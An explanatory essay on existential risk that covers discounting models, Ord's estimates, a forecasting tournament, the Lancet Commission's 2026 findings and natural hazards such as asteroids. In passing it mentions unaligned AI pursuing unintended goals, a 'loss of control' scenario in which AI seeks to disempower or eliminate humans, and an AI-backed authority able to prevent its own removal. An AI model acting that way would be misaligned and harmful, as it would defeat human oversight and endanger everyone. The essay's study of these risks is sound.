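A better reason to discount the future is that it may never arrive. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year for this risk in his 2006 review of climate change. At that rate, humanity can expect about another 1,000 years. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, humanity can expect about 10,000 years. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, the same as if the risk were a constant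 0.018% a year. This is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's because most of the expected years come from the longer future.

### Why a high risk makes survival worth less

If the chance of extinction works like a discount rate, the people most worried about extinction should also expect the shortest future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, develops this point with a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski had proposed. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next with (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

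V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that some policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, and v + V = v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

The r cancels out because a higher risk gives the policy more to remove but also shortens the future it protects, and in this model the two effects exactly offset each other.

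If Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk applied to every century, the future would be worth 5v, where v is the value of a century of human existence. Halving this century's risk would raise that to 5.5v. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the future would be worth 999v, but halving this century's risk would still add 0.5v. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only v. That is an enormous benefit, a century of life for the whole world, but far less than Sagan's 100,000 centuries. Thorstad points out that removing a trillionth of the risk might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

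Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the starting risk is higher. It is worth 0.06v if the starting risk is 1 in 6, and 0.6v if it is 1 in 60. Assuming that life keeps getting better raises the value of prevention only a little. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number (the tenth century is worth 10v), cutting a 1 in 6 risk by a tenth gains 0.6v instead of 0.1v. If it grows with the square of the number, the gain is 6.6v. A policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever would gain about 0.67v under the original assumptions.

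Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that well-known estimates overstate the benefits of prevention, partly because they ignore background risk. He also criticises them for using the risk over the whole future when they should use the risk in a given period, and for neglecting how populations change.

### The time of perils

The result changes if the risk does not stay constant. Many people who think the present risk is high also accept the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Let the dangerous period last N centuries with risk r, after which the risk per century falls to s. A safe world is worth v(1 − s)/s, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

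f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. Almost all of any large gain comes from the second term, which covers the safe centuries afterwards. For r = 1/6 and a policy that removes a tenth of this century's risk, the gains are:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
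|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14v | 3.3v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 139v | 32v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's text credits two centuries of 20% risk, followed by 0.1%, with a gain of 160v, but his own formula gives 16v.)

A large gain requires both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, illustrates the need for a short period. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should spend heavily on surviving it. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

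For humanity to expect to last Sagan's 10 million years, the later risk would have to be about 1 in 100,000 per century. Natural risk would have to be well under the 1 in 8,700 limit implied by the survival record, and human-caused risk would have to almost disappear.

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Uniting all countries would give each government more reason to protect the whole world, but at least two countries already contain over 15% of the world's people, and many have 5%, so he thinks unity could make prevention at most twenty times as important to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety and less on extra consumption. Thorstad replies that people worried about AI and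 engineered pathogens blame new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from natural disasters, but on Ord's estimates these are only a tiny part of the total risk.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to suppress every later threat. This is a large omission, because the proposal is one of the few that might make the risk fall both quickly and permanently. But an authority that could prevent every catastrophe could probably also prevent its own removal, so avoiding extinction this way might lock civilisation into its rule permanently.

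The hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 100,000 per century after two dangerous centuries, and that otherwise it stays at 1 in 6 per century forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then gain about 14v, nearly all of it from that 1% chance. Thorstad's low values therefore hold only if we are nearly certain that no safe period is coming. But a smaller chance of a longer future would raise the value in the same way, and many people distrust a method in which the least likely futures determine what we should do today.

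### How the comparison of risks changes

If only people now alive count, extinction is hardly worse than a disaster that kills most of them, so risks that are deadly but seldom final rank higher. Suppose a war has a 5% chance of happening this century, would kill half the world's population, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction if it happens. Suppose also that a pathogen has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. The war is five times as large a risk measured by expected deaths, with about 208 million against the pathogen's 42 million, but the pathogen is a hundred times more likely to cause extinction.

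The pathogen becomes the larger risk overall once later generations together count for more than about four times the present population. This threshold is low, because even with a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, the future has an expected value of five centuries of human existence, which is enough time for roughly six more populations with today's size and life expectancy. Thorstad's argument therefore challenges putting extinction ahead of poverty more strongly than it challenges putting the pathogen ahead of the war.

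Lock-in and collapse move further than either, depending on what one values.

| What counts | Extinction compared with a 99% loss and recovery | Which risks move up |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | About 1% worse | Wars and pandemics that kill many people but seldom everyone |
| All happiness, whoever has it | Far worse if the future is long and good | Extinction, followed by collapse |
| The highest achievements in science, art and justice | Far worse | Collapse and stagnant lock-in, almost level with extinction |
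| Suffering much more than happiness | Possibly better in the long run | Lock-in that keeps people in misery |

Someone unsure which row is right could weight each by how plausible it seems. Sagan's 500 trillion people are about 60,000 times the present population, so even a 1 in 15,000 chance that they all count fully would put the pathogen ahead of the war. This method nearly always favours the view with the largest numbers, which is a reason to doubt it. A person confident that only the living count could reasonably reject it and still rank the war first.

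## How the probabilities are estimated

Researchers have four ways to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. They can count how often similar events have happened, multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, rely on one well-informed person's judgement, or survey many forecasters. Nobody can check the estimates directly, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Most estimates mix these methods. For example, someone judging the risk from pandemics might start from the history of pandemics and then adjust for new laboratory techniques.

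### Counting past events

Counting works well for things that happen often, such as house fires. When something has never happened, the record can still put a limit on its probability. At a constant yearly probability p, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves an upper limit of about

p = 3 / n

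The limit is low for natural extinction risk because the record is long, but it is much less useful for newer dangers. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no two of them have fought a nuclear war in those 77 years, so the limit is a little under 4% a year. At that rate, a nuclear war within a century would be about 98% likely. But a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 also fits the record and would make such a war only 1% likely.

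Near misses provide a little more data. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, a recent commission of the medical journal The Lancet counted 22 accidents and 21 close calls with nuclear weapons between 1948 and 2010. If each close call had a 1% chance of turning into a war, the chance of at least one war was 19%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was 2%. Historians have to guess how likely each close call was to start a war. Even a reliable probability of war would leave open whether a war could end humanity.

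For AI, there is nothing to count. People have never shared the planet with machines more capable than themselves.

### Multiplying steps

A second approach splits the disaster into stages, as the three-stage formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues does. To estimate the risk from an engineered pathogen, a researcher might ask how likely it is that someone makes one, that it escapes or someone releases it, that it spreads worldwide, and that it kills everyone. Each question has some evidence, such as records of laboratory accidents for the second and models of epidemics for the third. Two people who disagree about the total can also find which step they disagree about.

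The disadvantage of estimating a risk step by step is that errors multiply. If a disaster needs six steps and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. At 60% per step it is 4.7%, and at 80% it is 26%. For an event without precedent, hardly anyone can tell whether a step has a 60% or an 80% chance.

People also find it hard to estimate the probability of a late step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. If terrorists have released an engineered pathogen, the police and the laboratories have already failed, so hospitals and border controls may be worse than average too. Someone who forgets this will make the later probabilities too low. And a chain describes only one route to disaster. Each added step lowers the estimate, while other routes, which would raise it, are easy to leave out.

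Very low estimates deserve particular suspicion. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in a million, but the model has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case. The overall risk is then about 1 in 90,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known estimates by one person are those in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). They cover the hundred years from 2020.

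| Cause | Chance of an existential catastrophe | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
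| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks, excluding pandemics** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **All risks together** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

"Unaligned" AI means systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. All the estimates include unrecoverable collapse and lock-in as well as extinction. For slow disasters such as climate change, Ord's table includes any catastrophe that becomes unavoidable within the century, even if the worst comes later.

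Ord intends each number only to be the right order of magnitude and thinks it could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means anything from about 3% to 30%. The rows do not quite add up to the totals, and he left them that way partly to avoid a false impression of precision.

Ord's estimates also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. In an interview about the book, he put the total risk at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly carried on ignoring the risks. Two people who agree about how dangerous a technology is could therefore give different probabilities because one expects governments to respond better.

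Two of the rows name no particular disaster. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dangers that Ord discusses more briefly, such as nanotechnology, hazardous scientific experiments and permanent dystopias. "Unforeseen anthropogenic risks" covers what nobody has thought of yet. To show why this row is needed, Ord imagines asking the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the human-caused dangers in his book, including nuclear weapons, which existed 15 years later. People today are probably missing some too.

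There is no good way to tell whether the unforeseen risk is 1 in 30 or 1 in 300. But leaving the row out would mean assuming the risk is zero, which is harder to defend than either number. The two rows add up to about 5%, more than 50 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, so a large part of his total offers little guidance about which specific threat to work on.

A single author can consider any kind of evidence, including arguments that don't fit into a model. But readers can't see how the author got from the evidence to a number like 1 in 30, and another well-read person might have written 1 in 300. Such judgements can also go wrong. Ord, for example, wrote in his book that a war between great powers this decade seemed "almost unthinkable". Two years after it came out, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States and Russia came closer to fighting each other than he had thought likely.

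He quoted that passage in a talk in February 2024. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, went back over four of the risks and said which way each had moved:

- **Climate change: down.** Emissions are heading for the lower middle of the range that scientists had considered, well below the worst case. The likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which had stood at 1.5 to 4.5°C for about 40 years, has narrowed to 2.5 to 4°C. Much of the existential risk came from the top of both ranges.
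- **Nuclear war: up.** Besides the war in Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and stockpiles seemed likely to grow again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear dangers, had also left the field.
- **Pandemics: mixed.** Covid exposed weak institutions, and governments spent little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. But researchers produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten. AI could make it easier for more people to build a pathogen.
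- **AI: mixed.** Ord thought the move from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects, the race between large companies was bad, and the new interest from governments was good.

Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had changed enough to alter them. He was partly reassured about AI because language models are not inherently agents, meaning systems that act on their own to reach a goal. But he expected that people would be able to turn them into agents, and companies have since done so on a large scale, so this reason for reassurance is now weaker.

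The talk also distinguishes between a change in a risk and a change in what we know about it. Lower emissions reduced the danger from climate change. The narrower estimated range for warming gave people a reason to lower their estimates of that danger, even though the climate was as sensitive as before.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can rely less on a single person's estimate by asking many people and having them argue with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions.

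The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions with their own group, moved into mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could change their forecasts throughout.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years, but participants could not wait until 2100 to be paid for the long-run questions. For those, the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would answer. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, since careful people should reach similar conclusions, but it can also reward them for predicting a mistake that others share. The organisers also gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

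The questions defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The groups were proportionally further apart on AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* relays median estimates for AI-caused extinction of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For AI-caused catastrophe, the medians were 2.1% and 12%.

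Which risk ranks first depends on whether the estimate is for catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.1%), but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their median estimates imply that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would end humanity, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

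*The Extinction Tournament* describes the organisers' plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and arrive at good shared forecasts. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group moved the other much in four months of discussion. This is strange if both sides only wanted the truth, because each should have treated the other's disagreement as evidence. Each group may have thought the other lacked the skill that mattered. Experts could doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI, and superforecasters could doubt that people who have spent years worrying about a danger judge it fairly.

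*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later study by the institute, compares the two groups' accuracy on 38 short-run questions with answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, and experts had also thought it unlikely.

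The institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the results do not show whether 1% or 6% is the better estimate.

The mistake about AI still gives some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that they stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. When they assumed that AI would reach roughly human-level ability by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Someone who now accepts that assumption but otherwise trusts the superforecasters should therefore put the risk at more than 1.5%, about half the experts' number, instead of 0.38%.

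Two of the organisers had explained why tournaments suit this subject badly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasters wait a very long time to learn how accurate they were, and that it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcomes. Superforecasters became good by getting quick feedback on hundreds of questions. Nobody has had such feedback about the year 2100, and a literature review cited in the forum post *Is it so much to ask* found no good data on whether short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts.

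### The Lancet Commission

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 people from different fields, looked for the largest causes of future ill health that policy could address, whether or not they threatened everyone's survival. It presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

The Lancet Commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commissioners compared plausible best and worst scenarios for each threat and added up the difference from 2025 to 2100. For climate change, the best case was about 1.8°C of warming and the worst was 4.4°C. Holding warming to the lower level would save 1.89 billion healthy years, according to UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named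 as threats to human extinction by 2100*.

Seventeen threats passed the threshold of one billion years. The full list in Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* looks very different from Ord's:

- **Extinction potential:** nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI.
- **Environment and infection:** climate change, air pollution, naturally occurring pandemics and antimicrobial resistance.
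- **Society:** conventional war, cuts to international health aid, income inequality and low educational attainment.
- **Personal health:** obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, high alcohol use, poor mental health, childhood malnutrition and unhealthy ageing.

The Commission singled out nuclear conflict and AI because it thought each could affect everyone. A nuclear winter could cause a worldwide famine, and AI could help someone make biological weapons. Common Dreams quotes the commissioners as also including in their category of malicious use a "loss of control" in which AI systems come to seek the disempowerment or elimination of humans. The commissioners considered both catastrophes unlikely, and their label means only that extinction is possible.

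The Commission's list leaves out some threats that could end humanity. In CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, co-chair Christopher Murray says that the Commission excluded meteors and that it was too early to include mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. The list also has no separate entry for engineered pandemics, which appear only as something that AI might help to cause.

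People could lose about 10.4 billion healthy years of life to malicious AI by 2100, roughly as many as to natural pandemics or obesity, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. Researchers have decades of data for the obesity estimate, but no global AI disaster has ever happened, and the forecasters who worked with the Commission disagreed widely about how likely one is.

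The total for AI also can't be converted into a probability of extinction. Killing 10 billion people with 40 healthy years left each would take away 400 billion healthy years, so a 2.6 percentage point difference in the chance of extinction would be enough to produce the whole 10.4 billion, but smaller AI disasters could produce it too. The Commission stops counting in 2100 and so gives no weight to anyone born later, which is why obesity can look as serious as a threat to all future generations.

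The Commission's history is a small example of how hard it is to foresee risks. IHME's *Tackling global health threats* (2022) announced the project and listed threats including pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and antimicrobial resistance. AI was not on the list, although the organisers left room for other threats that might emerge.

### Why the estimates differ

The table sets the three sources side by side, with Ord's numbers as percentages. The tournament columns contain medians.

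| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe, 2020–2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Domain experts: extinction by 2100 | Lancet Commission: extinction potential by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | Yes |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | Only as part of AI |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | Yes |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No separate question | No separate question | No |
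| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | No |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.004% | Meteors excluded |
| Unforeseen and other human causes | 5.3% | No separate question | No separate question | Not listed |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% | No total |

The tournament's numbers for nuclear war and the natural causes come from Corsa Online's *Investigadores estiman el riesgo de extinción humana para el año 2100*. Accounts of the tournament disagree about the experts' number for engineered pathogens, so the 1% figure is the least reliable entry in the table.

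Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all put AI first and natural causes near the bottom. Their estimates for natural causes other than pathogens are within a factor of three of each other, which is about the error Ord allows for in his own numbers. They differ most on engineered pathogens, where the experts' estimate is 100 times the superforecasters' and Ord's is over 300 times. So Ord and the experts rank engineered pathogens as more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters rank them as less dangerous.

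Ord's estimates should be higher than the others because they cover collapse and lock-in as well as extinction, but this difference can explain only part of the gap. His estimate for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'. For the definition to explain all of that, about 96% of existential catastrophes from AI would have to leave more than 5,000 people alive. The difference in definitions makes the nuclear war estimates more surprising, because the experts gave extinction alone over five times the probability that Ord gave to extinction, collapse and lock-in together. The tournament's definition is also slightly wider than true extinction, since it would count a population of 4,000 as extinct even though, by Rodriguez's estimate, that could be enough people to recover.

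Ord's estimate covers a century that ends 20 years after the tournament's period. If the risk were constant, those extra years would account for only about a fifth of his total. But superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at about 1 in a million, roughly 400 times lower than it would be if their 0.38% for the whole period were spread evenly. If most of the danger comes late, the extra 20 years could account for more than a fifth of Ord's total.

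The estimates depend on who gives them. In the tournament, nuclear specialists put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, while experts in other fields said 0.19%. For AI, the figures were 3% and 2%. The specialists may know more, or they may have chosen the field because they were worried, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Selection can also bias estimates downward. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right, and this habit could lead them to underestimate new risks.

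Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or scale one sees. When the institute asked the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave probabilities about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. On a percentage scale, 1% feels very small, and few people think of typing 0.0001. Superforecasters are more used to small numbers (they gave 0.0018% for natural pathogens), so the effect is probably weaker for them. But a difference that large makes it unwise to take any public survey on this subject literally.

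The superforecasters' estimates for the five causes in the tournament add up to about 0.5%, half of their total estimate of 1%. These figures are medians, which need not add up because the median forecaster can differ from one question to the next. Still, the gap is what one would expect if superforecasters, like Ord, left some room for dangers that nobody asked them about.

If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, the Commission counts this as malicious AI. In Ord's table it fits best under engineered pandemics, because the AI is still under its user's control. Someone who takes the AI estimate from one source and the pandemic estimate from the other could easily count the same disaster twice. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from engineered pathogens is 3%, and both include a 1.5% chance of a pathogen designed with AI. Adding the two gives 13%, but the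 correct total is 11.5%.

A total should count the shared disaster only once. When deciding what to work on, though, it makes sense to count it under both headings, because either better AI safeguards or stricter control of companies that make DNA to order could prevent it.

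## Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks

Humanity's long record of survival limits the risk from all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has discovered.

### The limit from survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that natural causes have always carried the same yearly risk of extinction, m. The chance that humanity survives t years is then

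P(survival) = exp(−m × t)

Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting that long would be exp(−200), a number with 86 zeros after the decimal point, so we can forget about a risk that high. To find the highest risk that still fits the record, we choose a survival chance and solve for m:

m = −ln(survival chance) / 200,000

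If humanity had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, the annual risk of extinction would be 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. If the chance was one in ten, the annual risk would be 2.3 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the true risk is below 1 in 14,000 and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000.

The "one in ten" is the chance that humans would have survived if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high.

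A longer record gives a lower limit:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly limit, one in a million | Yearly limit, one in ten | The one-in-ten limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 |
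| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

People usually quote the last row, and Ord's 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks is just below it, but it is also the most doubtful. The genus survived for two million years, but several of its species did not, including *Homo habilis*, which lasted about 700,000 years. One estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, works out at 1 in 560,000 per year, which is above the last row's limit. Humans probably do better than a typical mammal because they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, and our own ancestors may have driven some of the other human species to extinction. Still, the limit of 1 in 870 per century is safer because it uses only our own species. Even that is about 145 times lower than Ord's 1 in 6 for human-caused risks.

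### Whether the record can mislead

People can only find themselves in a species that has survived. Even if natural risks were so high that nearly every species like ours died young, the few that lived long enough to study their past would see an unbroken record of survival and might wrongly conclude that they had been safe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the lucky few would look back on a short record. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, and a species normally needed a million years to develop science, then nearly all the species that managed it before dying out would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against such a high risk. In their simplest model, where science arrives by a single chance event, the worst possible bias changes the survival chance from exp(−mt) to

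(1 + mt) × exp(−mt)

This makes little difference, raising the one-in-a-million limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 and the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The reply fails if science cannot develop early. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to develop it, any species that asked about its extinction risk would have survived that long, so our survival would not be evidence about the risk. But with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 500 million (the paper has 1 in 200 million). To believe the risk is that high, one would have to think early science even less likely than that. Some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the time needed to develop science does not look fixed. The fossil record of other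 mammals is also evidence of low natural risk, and it doesn't depend on whether humans survived.

The risk researcher Seth Baum (2022) raises an objection that is harder to answer in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*. Even if natural hazards have stayed the same for 200,000 years, people now rely on electricity and international trade, which early humans did not have. A disaster that destroyed these today might have passed almost unnoticed in the Stone Age.

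Solar storms did practically no harm for most of human history, but today one could damage power grids, pipelines and satellites. In 1859 a huge release of material from the Sun disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often this happens range from once a century to once in 500 years. Even stronger storms hit the Earth in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994. Some studies put the cost of a storm today in the trillions of dollars. Baum has not seen any that predict the collapse of civilisation, but he notes that nobody has looked closely at the worst cases.

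Natural events could also set off a nuclear war by mistake. In 1967, a solar storm interfered with an American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming ahead of an attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which a small object from space exploded and prompted some military reaction.

Civilisation in any form has a much shorter survival record, about 10,000 years, so the p = 3/n rule gives a weaker upper limit of about 1 in 3,300 per year, or 3% per century, on the risk of a natural disaster ending it everywhere. Industrial civilisation is roughly 250 years old, which gives a limit of over 1% a year, too high to rule out much.

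Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this. They apply their limit only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, but they note that it is still useful when modern life makes a hazard worse. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be, and perhaps more than 870 times. Some changes have also made humanity safer, since there are now billions of people spread across the continents.

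The disagreement is mostly about the risk of collapse, and how much a collapse matters depends on whether society would recover. Baum measures the long-term harm of a collapse as a fraction w of the harm of extinction. Suppose natural hazards have a 1% chance per century of causing a collapse. If w is 0.05, this is as bad as a 1 in 2,000 risk of extinction, five times Ord's total for natural risk. If w is 0.001, it is as bad as a 1 in 100,000 risk. Baum doesn't estimate w, and he concludes only tentatively that some natural risks may be large. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural hazards are unlikely to kill everyone, but it cannot show that modern society would survive a natural disaster.

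### How often the hazards occur

A second check is to look at each hazard separately. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected most of the intervals below, and dividing 100 years by each interval gives the chance per century.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
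| Impact that seriously disrupts photosynthesis | 15 million years | 1 in 150,000 |
| Super-eruption, newer estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Super-eruption, older estimate | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, long-lasting outflow of lava) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

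These are averages over very long periods, and for asteroids we can now do much better.

### Asteroids

The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 km wide. A large impact can start fires across the world, damage the ozone layer and fill the upper air with dust and sulphur compounds. The surface would become dark and cold, and most survivors would be at risk of famine. Ord thinks humanity might survive a 10 km asteroid but that the risk of extinction would be high. He considers the risk lower for asteroids between 1 and 10 km but doesn't rule out extinction. Baum has proposed treating anything over 100 metres as a possible global catastrophe because nobody knows how well modern societies would cope.

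80,000 Hours puts the chance of an impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid at about 1 in 5,000 per century, based on the historical average. But astronomers have now worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids over 1 km, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth, so the remaining risk comes from the other 5%. If these are as dangerous as the average asteroid of their size, the risk is 5% of 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 100,000 per century. This is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites.

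The estimated risk fell by a factor of 24 because governments paid for telescopes and for people to use them. The asteroids' paths didn't change, but astronomers learned that the large ones we know about will miss Earth. They could also have found one that was going to hit, and the survey would then have been worth far more because people would have had time to respond.

Smaller asteroids are harder to find. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find potentially hazardous objects near Earth, but some are as dark as charcoal and others stay in the glare of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can't see them. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) describes NEO Surveyor, a space telescope planned to solve this problem. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off instead of the light they reflect, so even dark ones should show up. NASA plans to launch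 it no earlier than September 2027. According to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026), the builders delivered its sunshade ahead of schedule in May 2026, and engineers were inspecting it in July.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how astronomers track a possible impact and rule it out. They discovered the asteroid, which is about 60 metres wide, in December 2024. It at first had a slim chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first threat notice. More observations soon ruled out the Earth but left a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. It was by then too faint for ordinary telescopes, so astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to find it again on 18 and 26 February 2026. It will miss the Moon by more than 20,000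 km, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

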